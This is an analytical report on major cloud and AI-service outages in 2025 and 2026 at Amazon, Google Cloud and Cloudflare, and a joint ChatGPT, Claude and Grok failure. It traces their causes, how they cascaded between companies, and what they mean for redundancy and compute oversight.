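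CyberCube (2025), which models risk for insurers, estimated insured losses alone at between $38 million and $581 million and expected them to fall near the lower end. Its model of insurers' portfolios suggested that the outage had affected more than 2,000 large organisations and perhaps 70,000 organisations in total, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. Customers bear most of the loss from such events because, as Actuarial Review explains, insurance contracts often exclude the first eight hours or more of an interruption and cap the payment after that.

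The design agency Tenscope produced a third estimate, of about $75 million an hour. The breakdown in ConsumerAffairs' *Massive AWS outage snarls the internet overnight* attributes $72,831,050 of this to Amazon alone. That figure exactly equals Amazon's total sales in 2024, $638 billion, divided by the number of hours in a year. The estimate is weak because it assumes that Amazon sold nothing during the outage and never recovered a delayed sale.

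All of these figures are far below the worst case insurers have considered. In 2017 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that an extreme cloud failure would cost $15 billion to $121 billion worldwide, according to Actuarial Review. Parametrix's upper estimate is about 4% of the low end of that range.

### Do large providers fail less often?

An outage this large doesn't show that customers would be better off running their own equipment. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports a general view that moving from self-run systems to the cloud improves cybersecurity, though it makes society more dependent on a few providers. There is less evidence about reliability than one might expect.

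Large providers have a good average record. Just after the outage, the consultant Roman Siewko, quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the past year and 99.95% over the past five. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the past year and 22 hours in all five, so most of the downtime came from a single day.

Comparable figures for customers' own equipment are hard to find, because organisations such as hospitals don't publish status pages for their server rooms. Half of the data centre operators in a 2025 survey had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years, Donnellan and colleagues report. In 2024, three-quarters of the 116 cloud regions that Uptime Institute studied had at least one issue. But a region contains many data centres, and its status page records small faults that a private operator might never count,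 so the higher figure doesn't show that the cloud is less reliable.

Donnellan and colleagues also list ten of the worst outages of 2025, which include failures at Amazon, Microsoft and the internet company Cloudflare as well as at organisations whose own systems failed. Attackers halted online sales at the retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days. The South Korean government permanently lost hundreds of terabytes of data in a battery fire. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar cost an estimated £1.9 billion, several times Parametrix's figure for all American companies in the Amazon outage. Moving to the cloud might not have saved Jaguar, since the attackers used stolen employee credentials. But the cases show how long an organisation can take to recover on its own, whereas Amazon had hundreds of engineers to call on and was mostly running again the same day.

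Critical cloud downtime fell from 244.8 hours in 2024 to 175.3 in 2025, according to Parametrix's *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant* (2026), but the October outage was the largest event the company had ever recorded. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) also found that availability improved overall while the worst cases got worse. Parametrix sells insurance against cloud outages and Uptime Institute certifies data centres, so their interests differ, but neither gains much from reporting that average cloud availability improved.

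The hundred firms in the earlier example made roughly this trade, and most operators seem to leave the shared risk out of their planning. In a 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, only 39% of operators included systemic risk from suppliers in their risk assessments.

### What Amazon fixed

Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactor in every region on the morning of the outage. Every region used the same design, and Howard said the race condition could have occurred in any of them at any time. Because it depended on unusual timing, two regions would have been unlikely to fail at the same moment, but customers who kept a backup in another region were relying on a system with the same fault.

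Amazon promised to fix the race condition before turning the automation back on. To address the failures that prolonged the outage, it also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, test how the server management program recovers, and restrict incoming work based on queue length.

There is good evidence that Amazon made the first fix. According to Howard, engineers had repaired the race condition and validated the repair by October 22, installed it in the first region by October 24, and had the automation working again in every region by October 28. To check the repair, they built a mathematical model of the system that let a computer work through the possible orders of events. The model showed that the original design was correct but the code had diverged from it over the years. Howard's talk covered only DynamoDB, so it doesn't show whether Amazon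 kept its other promises. The May 2026 outage didn't test those promises much, because it began with overheating in one zone.

A bad plan could still disconnect a whole region. Amazon has been dividing DynamoDB into separate cells. Each will have its own name and its own system for updating addresses, so a similar fault would cut off only some customers. The work began years before the outage but had not reached the address system when the outage happened. Amazon can't finish it until customers update the software their programs use to connect to the database, which Howard begged them to do in the talk.

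## Faults that spread worldwide in minutes: Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025

The bad plan that disconnected Amazon's database in October 2025 applied to one region, but two other failures that year spread worldwide. On June 12, Google Cloud copied a faulty record to all its regions within seconds. On November 18, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, sent a faulty file to every machine in its network. A second copy of a service in another region did not protect customers, because that region had received the same bad data.

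### A blank field at Google

Before Google Cloud opens a file or starts a machine for a customer, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much of a service it can use. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database of rules, so a fault in Iowa shouldn't affect Belgium. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies each rule change to every regional database almost at once.

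Google's full incident report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), gives the sequence:

1. On May 29 Google added a new type of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but no existing rule used the new check, so the faulty part of the code never ran.
2. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on June 12 (17:45 UTC), a new rule with some fields left blank entered the database. Copies reached every region within seconds.
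3. Service Control tried to apply the rule, looked for data that wasn't there, and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same rule and crashed again.

Google's code lacked two ordinary safeguards. It had no instructions for handling a blank field and no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a new function for internal projects first and then for one region at a time. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

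Engineers had built a "red button" that turned the new check off. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25, and finished applying it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, including Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read. Programs normally avoid this by waiting a random time before each new attempt, and longer after each failure, but Service Control didn't. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at once and send some traffic to other databases. Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

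According to a preliminary report by Google (2025), the other regions were fixed only at 12:48 pm, two hours after the outage began. The 40 minutes were therefore the time to the first fix, and many customers waited much longer. The report lists 75 affected cloud products, along with Gmail and nine other office services.

Google reported no effect on infrastructure that customers were already using, so a training run on its chips could probably have continued. But the affected products included Cloud Storage, and a run that couldn't save its progress there would have had to pause or risk losing the work since its last save.

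### From Google to Cloudflare to Cloudflare's customers

Cloudflare runs its own network, but in June 2025 it kept some important data with another company. Its Workers KV service stores settings, login details and web page files for customers and for many of Cloudflare's own products. The service keeps temporary copies around the world, but it relied on a central store for anything it had not copied recently. Hartman and Desai (2025) report in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* that when this store failed, about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed too. They blamed an unnamed outside provider, but a Cloudflare spokesperson quoted in CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* called it "a Google Cloud outage."

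Cloudflare continued to deliver websites, but products that needed Workers KV stopped working. Every login that used Cloudflare Access to check an employee's identity failed. Administrators also lost an emergency switch for disconnecting employees' devices from Cloudflare, because the switch needed Workers KV. Every request to Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers, failed. Errors peaked at 97% on AI Gateway, which passes customers' requests to models from several suppliers. A customer might have chosen AI Gateway so that it could switch suppliers if one failed, but switching would not have helped when the gateway itself was failing.

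Readers can trace the effects from one company to the next by combining the times in Google's and Cloudflare's reports with archived status updates from Anthropic (IsDown's *Elevated errors on the API, Console and Claude.ai*, 2025) and Google (Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues*, 2025).

| Time on June 12 (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17:45 | The faulty rule enters Google's database and spreads to every region |
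| 17:52 | Cloudflare staff see new devices failing to register |
| 18:06 | Cloudflare traces several separate failures to Workers KV |
| 18:23 | Anthropic reports errors across its services |
| About 18:25 | Google finishes turning off the faulty check |
| 18:41 | Anthropic names Google Cloud as the cause |
| 18:46 | Google posts its first public notice |
| 19:48 | All Google regions except Iowa have recovered |
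| About 20:25 | Iowa recovers, by the estimate in Google's full report |
| 20:26 | Anthropic sees success rates returning to normal |
| 20:28 | Cloudflare's services are back to normal |

Anthropic and Cloudflare both recovered within minutes of Google Cloud's Iowa region, which suggests they depended on that region in particular, although neither has confirmed it. Google's preliminary report puts Iowa's recovery later, at 20:49, which would make the recovery times match less closely.

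At Anthropic, image and file uploads stopped working while many text requests still succeeded, and errors later increased on all its models. OpenAI's customers had trouble logging in, which the company attributed to problems at "multiple external internet providers", according to IsDown's *Log in issues* (2025). OpenAI didn't name them, so the cause could have been Google, Cloudflare or both. Google's list of affected products includes the service businesses use to access its Gemini models. The evidence that the chatbot company Character.AI was affected is weaker, because The Atlanta Voice took the company's name from an outage-tracking website.

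Softgen, a company whose customers build apps with AI, had no obvious reason to monitor Google Cloud. Softgen's *Previous incidents* (2025) traces the company's problems to Anthropic and other AI suppliers, and through them to Google. A company that buys from two AI suppliers could still depend on a single cloud provider if both suppliers use it.

Cloudflare once had a backup for this kind of failure. Workers KV used to write everything to two outside providers and read from whichever responded first. Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Cloudflare dropped one provider in early 2025 because the two copies kept falling out of sync, the providers worked differently, and the one it dropped had frequent errors. Cloudflare knew this was riskier but meant to rely on a single provider only until it had built its own storage.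 After the outage, it could not simply go back to two providers, because the old equipment was gone and the code no longer worked properly.

That was a reasonable decision with unlucky timing, and probably a common one. A backup costs money and causes small problems every week, while the failure it guards against may not happen for years. Cloudflare has since stored a copy of all the data on its own machines, and its engineers can now switch Workers KV over within minutes if an outside provider fails.

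### An oversized file at Cloudflare

In November the fault was in Cloudflare's own systems. When someone visits a website that uses Cloudflare, their browser connects to a nearby Cloudflare machine instead of the website's server. That machine blocks attacks and unwanted bots. It answers from a stored copy if it has one, and otherwise passes the request to the website's server. Cloudflare serves about 20% of all websites, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025).

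Cloudflare recognises bots with a small machine-learning model that scores each request using a list of traits, called features. A database query rebuilds this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network because attackers change their methods quickly.

At 11:05 UTC on November 18, engineers began changing the database's permissions to make access safer and more reliable. The query for the features didn't specify which part of the database to search. Under the old permissions it returned results from only one part, but under the new ones it also returned results from the underlying tables, so it listed features more than once. The program reading the file reserved memory for up to 200 features. When a file with more than that arrived, the program stopped with an error instead of discarding the file and using the previous one.

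Cloudflare (2025) reports in its post-mortem that the file doubled in size, but also that the normal number of features is about 60. Doubling that would produce only 120, so the explanation is incomplete. It is still clear enough that a valid change in one system produced a file that another system could not read.

Visitors began seeing error pages between 11:20 and 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare later said the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match its own timeline. The outage was the company's worst since 2019.

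Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, and those already on it got errors. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people.

The fault affected companies including X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes. People could not reach ChatGPT or Claude because their requests stopped at Cloudflare. The models run in other companies' data centres, which the fault didn't reach, so the chips running them could have been working normally while receiving fewer requests. A map of who rents chips from whom would not have shown this risk, because Cloudflare doesn't supply the computing power for OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models. An oversight scheme for compute providers would have no reason to cover Cloudflare, even though both companies relied on it.

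### When the status page fails too

Customers, journalists and regulators usually check the provider's status page first to find out what is wrong. On June 12 Google took about an hour to post anything there, because the outage had also disabled the system behind the page. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring either, because it ran on Google Cloud.

Outsiders worked out the cause sooner. Ventrata, whose software handles online orders and payments, reported trouble at 18:27 UTC, and Anthropic publicly blamed Google Cloud five minutes before Google's first notice. An overseer that received reports from major customers as well as providers would have had a useful head start.

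On November 18, Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack because the network kept failing and recovering. The database change was reaching the machines in the cluster gradually, so the file, which was regenerated every five minutes, was sometimes good and sometimes bad. Cloudflare's status page also went down, apparently by coincidence. It was hosted entirely outside Cloudflare's network, so some of the team thought that an attacker was targeting both. Cloudflare stopped distributing the bad file only at 14:24, almost three hours after an automated test had detected a problem.

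Customers also lost access to Cloudflare's dashboard, the website where they change their settings. Its login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had failed. Customers who were already logged in could continue, but most others could not log in to route their traffic around Cloudflare. After the main repair, a rush of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for most of an hour. The dashboard had also been unavailable to most users in June, when a failure in Workers KV caused Turnstile to fail.

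Those who found a way round Cloudflare might also have lost its protection against attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency changes and whether temporary workarounds were still in place.

Independent measurements were more dependable than the providers' own status pages. ThousandEyes saw the failures begin at about 11:30 UTC, and the error codes indicated that Cloudflare's servers were responding but could not process requests. Outsiders could therefore rule out a broken network connection, but they could not rule out an attack or discover the oversized file. The public depended on Cloudflare to disclose the file, which it did in a detailed explanation published the same evening.

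### Gradual release and urgent security updates

Both companies' main remedy was to gradually release the data that controls their software. They already released new software this way, so that a fault would appear in a small part of the network first, but they sent out control data, such as Google's quota rules and Cloudflare's list of features, everywhere at once. Google promised to copy such data in steps, with time to check it between steps. In December 2025, Cloudflare made a similar promise for its configuration changes in *Code Orange* (2025).

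Cloudflare had not finished this work when it had another worldwide failure on December 5. Researchers had just disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, software that many websites use, and Cloudflare was changing its filters to block attacks on it. Engineers released the main change gradually, but an internal testing tool was incompatible with it, so they turned the tool off through a system that updates every machine within seconds. This exposed a programming mistake that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes, according to the company's post-mortem.

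The same conflict between speed and caution had arisen on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the program try to read a 21st item of data when it had only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines, and people had to repair many of them by hand. Like Cloudflare, CrowdStrike distributed these updates quickly because attackers could strike during a phased release. Afterwards it also promised to release them in stages.

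Suppose a hypothetical provider protects a million websites, and a bad update takes them all offline for three hours, a loss of 3 million website-hours. Trying the update on 1% of the sites for ten minutes first would have cut the loss to about 1,700 website-hours. But the other 990,000 sites would then get every update ten minutes later, which adds up to 165,000 website-hours without the latest protection each time.

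If one update in a thousand is bad, the trial prevents an average of about 3,000 website-hours of downtime per update. The trial is therefore worthwhile if an hour offline does at least 55 times as much harm as an hour without the update. This is surely true of a routine change to a bot filter. It is less obvious for an update that protects against a vulnerability attackers are already using, because a website can recover from an hour offline but can't recover stolen data. A provider probably needs a fast route for such updates that still includes a few minutes of testing. The December change to the testing tool didn't need the fast route.

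Cloudflare had finished the project by May 2026, and its *Code Orange* (2026) describes gradual release as normal "in most cases". If a machine receives a file it can't read, it should now keep using the last good one. Cloudflare also created backup ways for engineers to reach 18 important internal services, because its own security checks had kept staff from their repair tools during the outages. More than 200 employees practised using them in April. For one major system, changes reach some non-paying customers first, so those customers bear more of the risk of a bad release.

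Both companies also had to decide what should happen when a check stops working. Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", which means letting requests through if it can't check them. Cloudflare Access instead blocks anyone it can't identify. In June this locked out legitimate employees, though letting everyone in would have been worse for a company with secrets to protect.

If a government asked providers to cap a customer's computing, a quota system like Google's would be the natural way to do it, but a system that fails open would lift the cap during an outage. On the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 chips running for three hours perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of a 10²⁶-operation training run. Officials could tolerate that if the provider kept recording usage while the cap was off, but if the recording also stopped, they would not know how much computing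 the customer had used.

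## The Google Cloud power failure in London, October 2026

The 2025 outages at Amazon, Google and Cloudflare all began with software faults. On October 20, 2026, one of the three zones in Google Cloud's London region lost electricity after a cable failed outside the building. Providers build separate zones for this kind of accident, and the other two zones never lost power. Customers across the region still had trouble for hours, including some who had paid for a standby copy of their database in a second zone.

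According to the incident report Google Cloud (2026) published on November 4, the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. The computers were without power for only about 80 minutes of that time. All times below are London time.

### Five sources of power and one controller

On paper, the data centre had five sources of power.

| Source | What happened on October 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Main feed A | Carried the whole site until an underground cable on the utility's network failed at 06:53 |
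| Main feed B | Live as far as the building, but engineers had opened its switch to make repairs |
| Batteries | Took over at once and ran out about seven minutes later |
| Diesel generators | Never received the signal to start |
| Standby utility connection | Needed staff to switch it on by hand; supplied power from 07:54 |

The repairs to feed B followed a generator test on October 14 that revealed problems. While feed B was under repair, the site had only one working feed, which would have been a modest risk if the generators had started.

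A controller, a small industrial computer, decides when to start the backup generators. It checked whether either feed had voltage, but its sensors were on the utility's side of the switches. Feed B was live up to its open switch, so the sensor there registered normal voltage even though none reached the building. The controller didn't check whether the switch was open, so it sent no start signal. Staff then tried to move the site to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked the command because of the same reading. The batteries ran out before staff could finish making the change by hand.

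An ordinary generator test could easily miss this mistake, because it matters only when engineers have disconnected a feed that is still live and the other feed fails. If one feed fails while both are connected, the other carries the load. If both go dead, the sensors correctly register no voltage and the generators start.

### Why the second controller didn't help

The site had a backup controller, but it ran the same program and read the same sensors as the first, so it made the same error at the same moment. The backup would have helped if a circuit in the first controller had burnt out, but it couldn't protect against a mistake in the program they shared.

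The second controller was a duplicate of the first and ran the same program, so it was not an independent backup. Suppose each controller fails to start the generators in one emergency out of 1,000, and half of those failures come from errors in the program. Those errors would stop both controllers, so both would fail in about one emergency out of 2,000. The second controller therefore only halves the risk, and a third identical one would reduce it very little further.

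Buying the second controller from a different manufacturer might not have been enough either. Its engineers could have written different code with the same result if they had been given the same sensors and the same instruction to start the generators when neither feed has voltage. A better second check would measure something other than voltage on the feeds. For example, a device that started the generators whenever the batteries had been draining for a minute would probably have worked here, whatever the feed sensors registered.

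The site's staff were its most independent backup, because they could see the building losing power and switch supplies without the controller. But they needed an hour, and the batteries were designed to last about five minutes. Google has since rewritten the emergency procedure so that staff can complete the manual steps before the batteries run out, and they practise it twice per shift.

Backup power fails often enough that it deserves as much suspicion as the supply it backs up:

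- In Google's Ohio region, batteries failed in March 2025 when one zone lost utility power, disrupting more than 20 services for over six hours, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted*.
- At Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI, a short circuit in February 2026 set off the battery system's own protection, which cut power to the equipment before the system had finished switching to a bypass, as Nebius' *incident post mortem analysis eu north 1 service disruption* explains.
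- Nebius had another power failure two weeks later, while a site was running on a temporary power arrangement for planned maintenance, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis*.
- In the Netherlands, a voltage drop of three milliseconds led to nearly 15 hours of disruption to three services in July 2026, according to an earlier incident report by Google Cloud (2026).

The second Nebius failure is the closest parallel to London. Maintenance removes part of a site's protection and puts the rest into an unusual state that engineers may never have tested. After the London failure, Google froze planned maintenance at sites with similar power layouts. It also began checking the controllers at similar sites worldwide for the same mistake, with a target date of November 15.

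### How the failure reached zones that had power

The electrical failure stayed inside one zone. Google gives two main reasons why customers in the other two noticed it.

The first was a surge of displaced work. At 07:09, automatic systems began moving databases, queries and virtual machines to the working zones, which soon ran out of spare capacity. If three equal zones are each 70% busy, losing one leaves the other two needing 105% of their capacity. Two zones can absorb the work of the third only if each was at most two-thirds busy, and the extra work of restarting everything lowers that limit further. Google hasn't said how busy its London zones were, but they evidently had too little room. Engineers gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity in advance, so a company that had planned to rent extra machines in an emergency had to wait.

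The other reason was that control systems in the working zones relied on machines in the zone that had lost power. A machine without power sends no reply, not even a refusal, so the program that made the request waits until a time limit expires. In a hypothetical example, a control system with 100 workers, each taking a tenth of a second per request, handles 1,000 requests a second. If a third of the requests need a reply from a machine without power and the time limit is 30 seconds, the average request takes about ten seconds. The system then handles only about ten requests a second, 99% fewer than before, even though two-thirds of the machines it depends on still work.

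Some of the failover systems also failed, which mattered most to customers who had paid for extra protection:

- Cloud SQL, a database service, offers customers a standby in a second zone. Some databases switched over immediately. Others depended on a storage system that keeps copies of a disk in two zones, and it failed to handle the unusual order in which equipment went down. Most of these databases recovered only at about 09:00, after power had returned to the original zone.
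- AlloyDB, another database service, took up to 95 minutes to begin its automatic failovers because the notifications that trigger them arrived late. The slowest failovers therefore began after the power was back.
- Apigee X, which manages traffic between applications, keeps three copies of its data and needs two of them to work. Google meant to put one copy in each zone, but a configuration error had put two in the zone that lost power. Affected customers saw errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes.

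Customers could hardly have discovered in advance that Apigee's copies were misplaced. They had bought a service designed to survive the loss of any one of the three zones, but the misplaced copies meant that losing one particular zone would take it down.

Other services worked as designed. Bigtable, a database for very large collections of data, moved customers with copies in several zones to working zones that had enough capacity. Dataflow, which processes data in bulk, began routing new batch jobs away from the failed zone within about a minute. Google found no effects outside the London region. Paying for several zones is still worthwhile, but a customer can't assume that every service spread across them will survive losing one.

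Recovery took most of the six hours. Power reached the computers again at 08:20, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and had to check their data. Engineers kept customers' machines off until about noon to avoid losing data. By 13:08, 99.5% of virtual machines were healthy, although some databases took until the evening to recover.

### Who was affected, and how anyone could tell

Google's monitoring alerted its engineers at 07:04, four minutes after the computers lost power. The first public notice, archived in Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), appeared more than two and a half hours later, at 09:35, and gave no cause or workaround. At 10:24 Google suggested that customers move to another zone or region "if feasible". Google first mentioned power at 12:12, a minute after making its services available again.

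The delay matters because moving to a backup can be costly and risky, so a customer who expects the fault to last ten minutes will sensibly wait. Google has promised to turn internal alerts about a whole location into public notices automatically.

The British digital bank Revolut has the clearest public link to the outage. Its status page listed card payments and cash withdrawals as affected, and customers in Singapore also lost transfers and currency exchange. An unnamed source blamed Google Cloud in an early Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *Google Cloud services face outage in London* (2026). In a later version, published by KSL as *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, Revolut itself said the outage had disrupted its services.

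The evidence that the failure affected other organisations varies. ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026), an Associated Press story, named Lloyds, Halifax and HSBC as affected. But EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026) points out that Lloyds and HSBC did not attribute their problems to Google in their statements. The link between the courts' problems and Google rests on press reports, including International Business Times UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) and Kuner's *Google Cloud power failure blamed as major European outage continues* (2026).

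| Organisation | Trouble | Evidence of a link to Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revolut | Card payments, cash withdrawals and transfers | Revolut's own statement to Reuters |
| Lloyds, Halifax and HSBC | Customers had difficulty using online services | Press reports and timing; Lloyds and HSBC named no supplier |
| Courts in England and Wales | Video links for remote hearings failed | Press reports |
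| Royal Mail | Aware of problems; deliveries unaffected | Press reports; Royal Mail gave no cause |
| NHS England, DPD and Rightmove | Users reported faults | Mainly reports on Downdetector |
| ING Germany | Website and app problems | ING saw no sign of an outside cause |

Kuner listed ING Germany among the affected firms, which is probably wrong given the bank's own statement. When a large provider is down, reporters and users tend to blame it for every fault they see. They may also fail to link an outage to Google when it was the cause, since a bank may not want to name its suppliers. Nobody has published a complete list of affected firms, and Google's regulators, who had gained direct oversight of the company in July, had to ask it and the affected firms what had happened.

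The power failure mainly affected services other than AI, but the October 27 version of Google Cloud's report listed Vertex AI Prediction, which runs AI models for customers, among the products that had trouble outside the zone that lost power.

### A second bank with eighteen systems

The usual advice after an outage is to spread work more widely. A second region would have protected a customer against everything that went wrong in London, but only a second provider would have protected it against Google's faulty rule of June 2025, which reached every region within seconds.

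Monzo, another British digital bank, runs its main systems on Amazon's cloud and keeps a backup bank, Monzo Stand-in, on Google's. The main platform has around 3,000 services, while Stand-in has just 18 systems, all running different code from the main platform, according to FStech's *Monzo customers hit by multi-hour outage*. Stand-in handles essentials such as card payments, cash withdrawals, incoming transfers and freezing a lost card.

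Monzo therefore avoided the mistake in the London controllers, where the backup ran the same program as the original. If it had copied its 3,000 services to Google's cloud, a programming error could have stopped both copies. Writing 18 simpler systems is also much cheaper than maintaining a full copy of the main platform, but customers can do less during a failure. American Banker's *Two-hour outage hits Monzo banking services* reports that Stand-in let some customers do basic things such as moving savings while the main platform was down, but other customers' subscription payments failed.

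Even so, complete independence is probably impossible. Stand-in needs each customer's approximate balance, so the main bank must send it some data, and could send bad data the same way. Both systems also depend on the card networks and the customer's phone. A second provider also adds complications. Eileen Haggerty of Netscout, which sells network monitoring, told FStech that outages are hard to diagnose because banking systems spread over several clouds and suppliers increasingly depend on one another.

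The London failure could at most have disabled Monzo's backup bank while its main bank kept running. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) is therefore not quite right that Monzo had built the backup "for exactly this scenario". Monzo's design would have helped Revolut, but the October 20 failure didn't test it.

An AI company could copy the idea by keeping a smaller model running on another provider's chips, ready to serve the customers with the most urgent needs. A full backup for training makes little economic sense. On the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 chips sitting idle for 6 hours and 8 minutes cost about $1.2 million, while a spare cluster kept waiting through a 29-day training run would cost $139 million. A developer would do better to accept the lost hours and store its saved copies elsewhere.

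### When every customer moves at once

A backup plan that works for one customer may fail if everyone has the same plan. Suppose the hundred firms in the earlier example each expect to rent 1,000 extra machines in an emergency, and the provider keeps 5,000 idle, enough for five firms. If a zone fails and all hundred try to move, 95 will get nothing, although each may have tested its plan successfully when demand was low.

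Moving to another provider has the same problem on a larger scale. Based on the market shares given earlier, if all of Google Cloud's customers moved to Amazon and Microsoft, those two would have to handle about 36% more work. If Amazon failed and its customers moved to Microsoft and Google, the increase would be about 74%. No company keeps that much equipment idle, especially AI chips.

Customers can avoid the rush by reserving capacity or by running their service in two places all the time, and either way they pay for machines they don't normally need. How much extra they need depends on the number of sites. If *N* equal sites must together survive the loss of any one, they need *N*/(*N* − 1) times the capacity of the normal load:

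| Sites | Capacity needed, as a multiple of normal load |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 |

A provider with many sites can therefore offer this protection more cheaply than a small one, which is a good argument for concentration. The argument holds only if failures stay at one site and the provider keeps the extra capacity free. Customers can't easily check that it does, and the provider would make more money by renting the machines out.

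### Accidents and attacks

Separate buildings are a good defence against accidents such as fires, but a weaker one against deliberate attacks. Someone able to destroy one building may well be able to destroy a second, and will have a reason to do so if the first attack has little effect. A service such as Apigee X, which needs two of its three copies, stops when two buildings are destroyed.

An attack would also do more lasting damage than the cable fault. Google's equipment in London was intact, but recovery still took almost five hours after power returned. When a water leak led to a fire at a Paris data centre in April 2023, Google Cloud (2023) recorded an incident lasting more than 27 hours and listed the whole Paris region as affected. If an attacker destroyed the machines, customers would depend entirely on copies stored elsewhere. A developer that lost 100,000 AI chips might wait months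 for replacements.

A second region in another country is much harder to hit in the same attack than a second zone in the same city, though a state at war might be able to reach both. A second region offers less protection against an intruder who steals an administrator's password, since the same account may control machines in every region.

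## The morning ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together, September 2026

On Thursday, September 3, 2026, nearly seven weeks before the London power failure, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were all failing at the same time. Many businesses keep an account with one of these competing services as a backup for another. None of the three companies seems to have published a full post-mortem, so outsiders must infer the causes from status pages, brief statements and later news reports.

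### What the companies reported

The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of Pacific time.

| Service | Start and end | What failed | Cause the company gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | Website, developer access, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 to 17:07 | Website, phone apps, developer access and Grok on X | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
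| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 16:55 | Most parts of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, for some users | Routing error |

Fifteen minutes after its first notice, Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause, but it never named the cause in its log, a copy of which appears in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026). By 15:25 only two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, were still failing. A spokesperson later spoke of an "infrastructure issue" without identifying an outside supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

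SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). It did not name the partners.

OpenAI said that its routing error lasted from 14:43 to 15:17, but its status page also recorded a later period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The length of the joint outage depends on whether one counts that later period. Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) compared the companies' timelines and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were affected simultaneously for 93 minutes. Counting only the routing error gives 34 minutes.

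OpenAI classed its incident as minor, while Anthropic classed its own as major. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that Downdetector received more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT in the United States at the peak, compared with roughly 1,400 about Claude and 1,200 about Grok. ChatGPT has far more users, so its higher count doesn't show that its fault was worse, but it does show that many people can notice an outage that the company classes as minor.

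### Why early reports blamed Microsoft

While the services were still down, 9to5Google suggested that the problem might lie with Microsoft's Azure cloud. This was a reasonable first guess, since users were reporting trouble with Azure too and all three AI companies buy capacity there. People also had trouble with Microsoft's email, according to The Express Tribune's *Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Microsoft email recover after disruption* (2026).

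The evidence soon went against a shared infrastructure failure. Some coverage had named Azure's East US region, but when Notebookcheck looked at Microsoft's status history on September 4, it found no entry for that region for September 3. Amazon and Google reported no cloud outages either. Cloudflare, whose faulty file had cut off both ChatGPT and Claude in November 2025, told ITPro that its services were "operating normally" (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*). An empty status page is weak evidence, but an Azure failure large enough to stop three AI services would also have stopped many other customers, who would have named Azure in their complaints.

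The Azure theory still appears in at least one official database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in its *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) describes the cause as "possibly linked to Microsoft Azure" and dates the outage to June 3, 2024. The error may come from confusion with an older event, since ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity failed together in early June 2024, as Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported. The OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views, but a researcher who used it to count joint outages would get the year and the suspected cause wrong.

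### How two competitors came to share a site

Elon Musk had once said that Anthropic "hates Western civilization", according to Fortune's *Big tech will spend nearly 700 billion on AI this year* (2026). But in May 2026 his company agreed to rent Anthropic all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The site has 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power, according to Data Center Richness' *Anthropic's AI Capacity Breakthrough* (2026).

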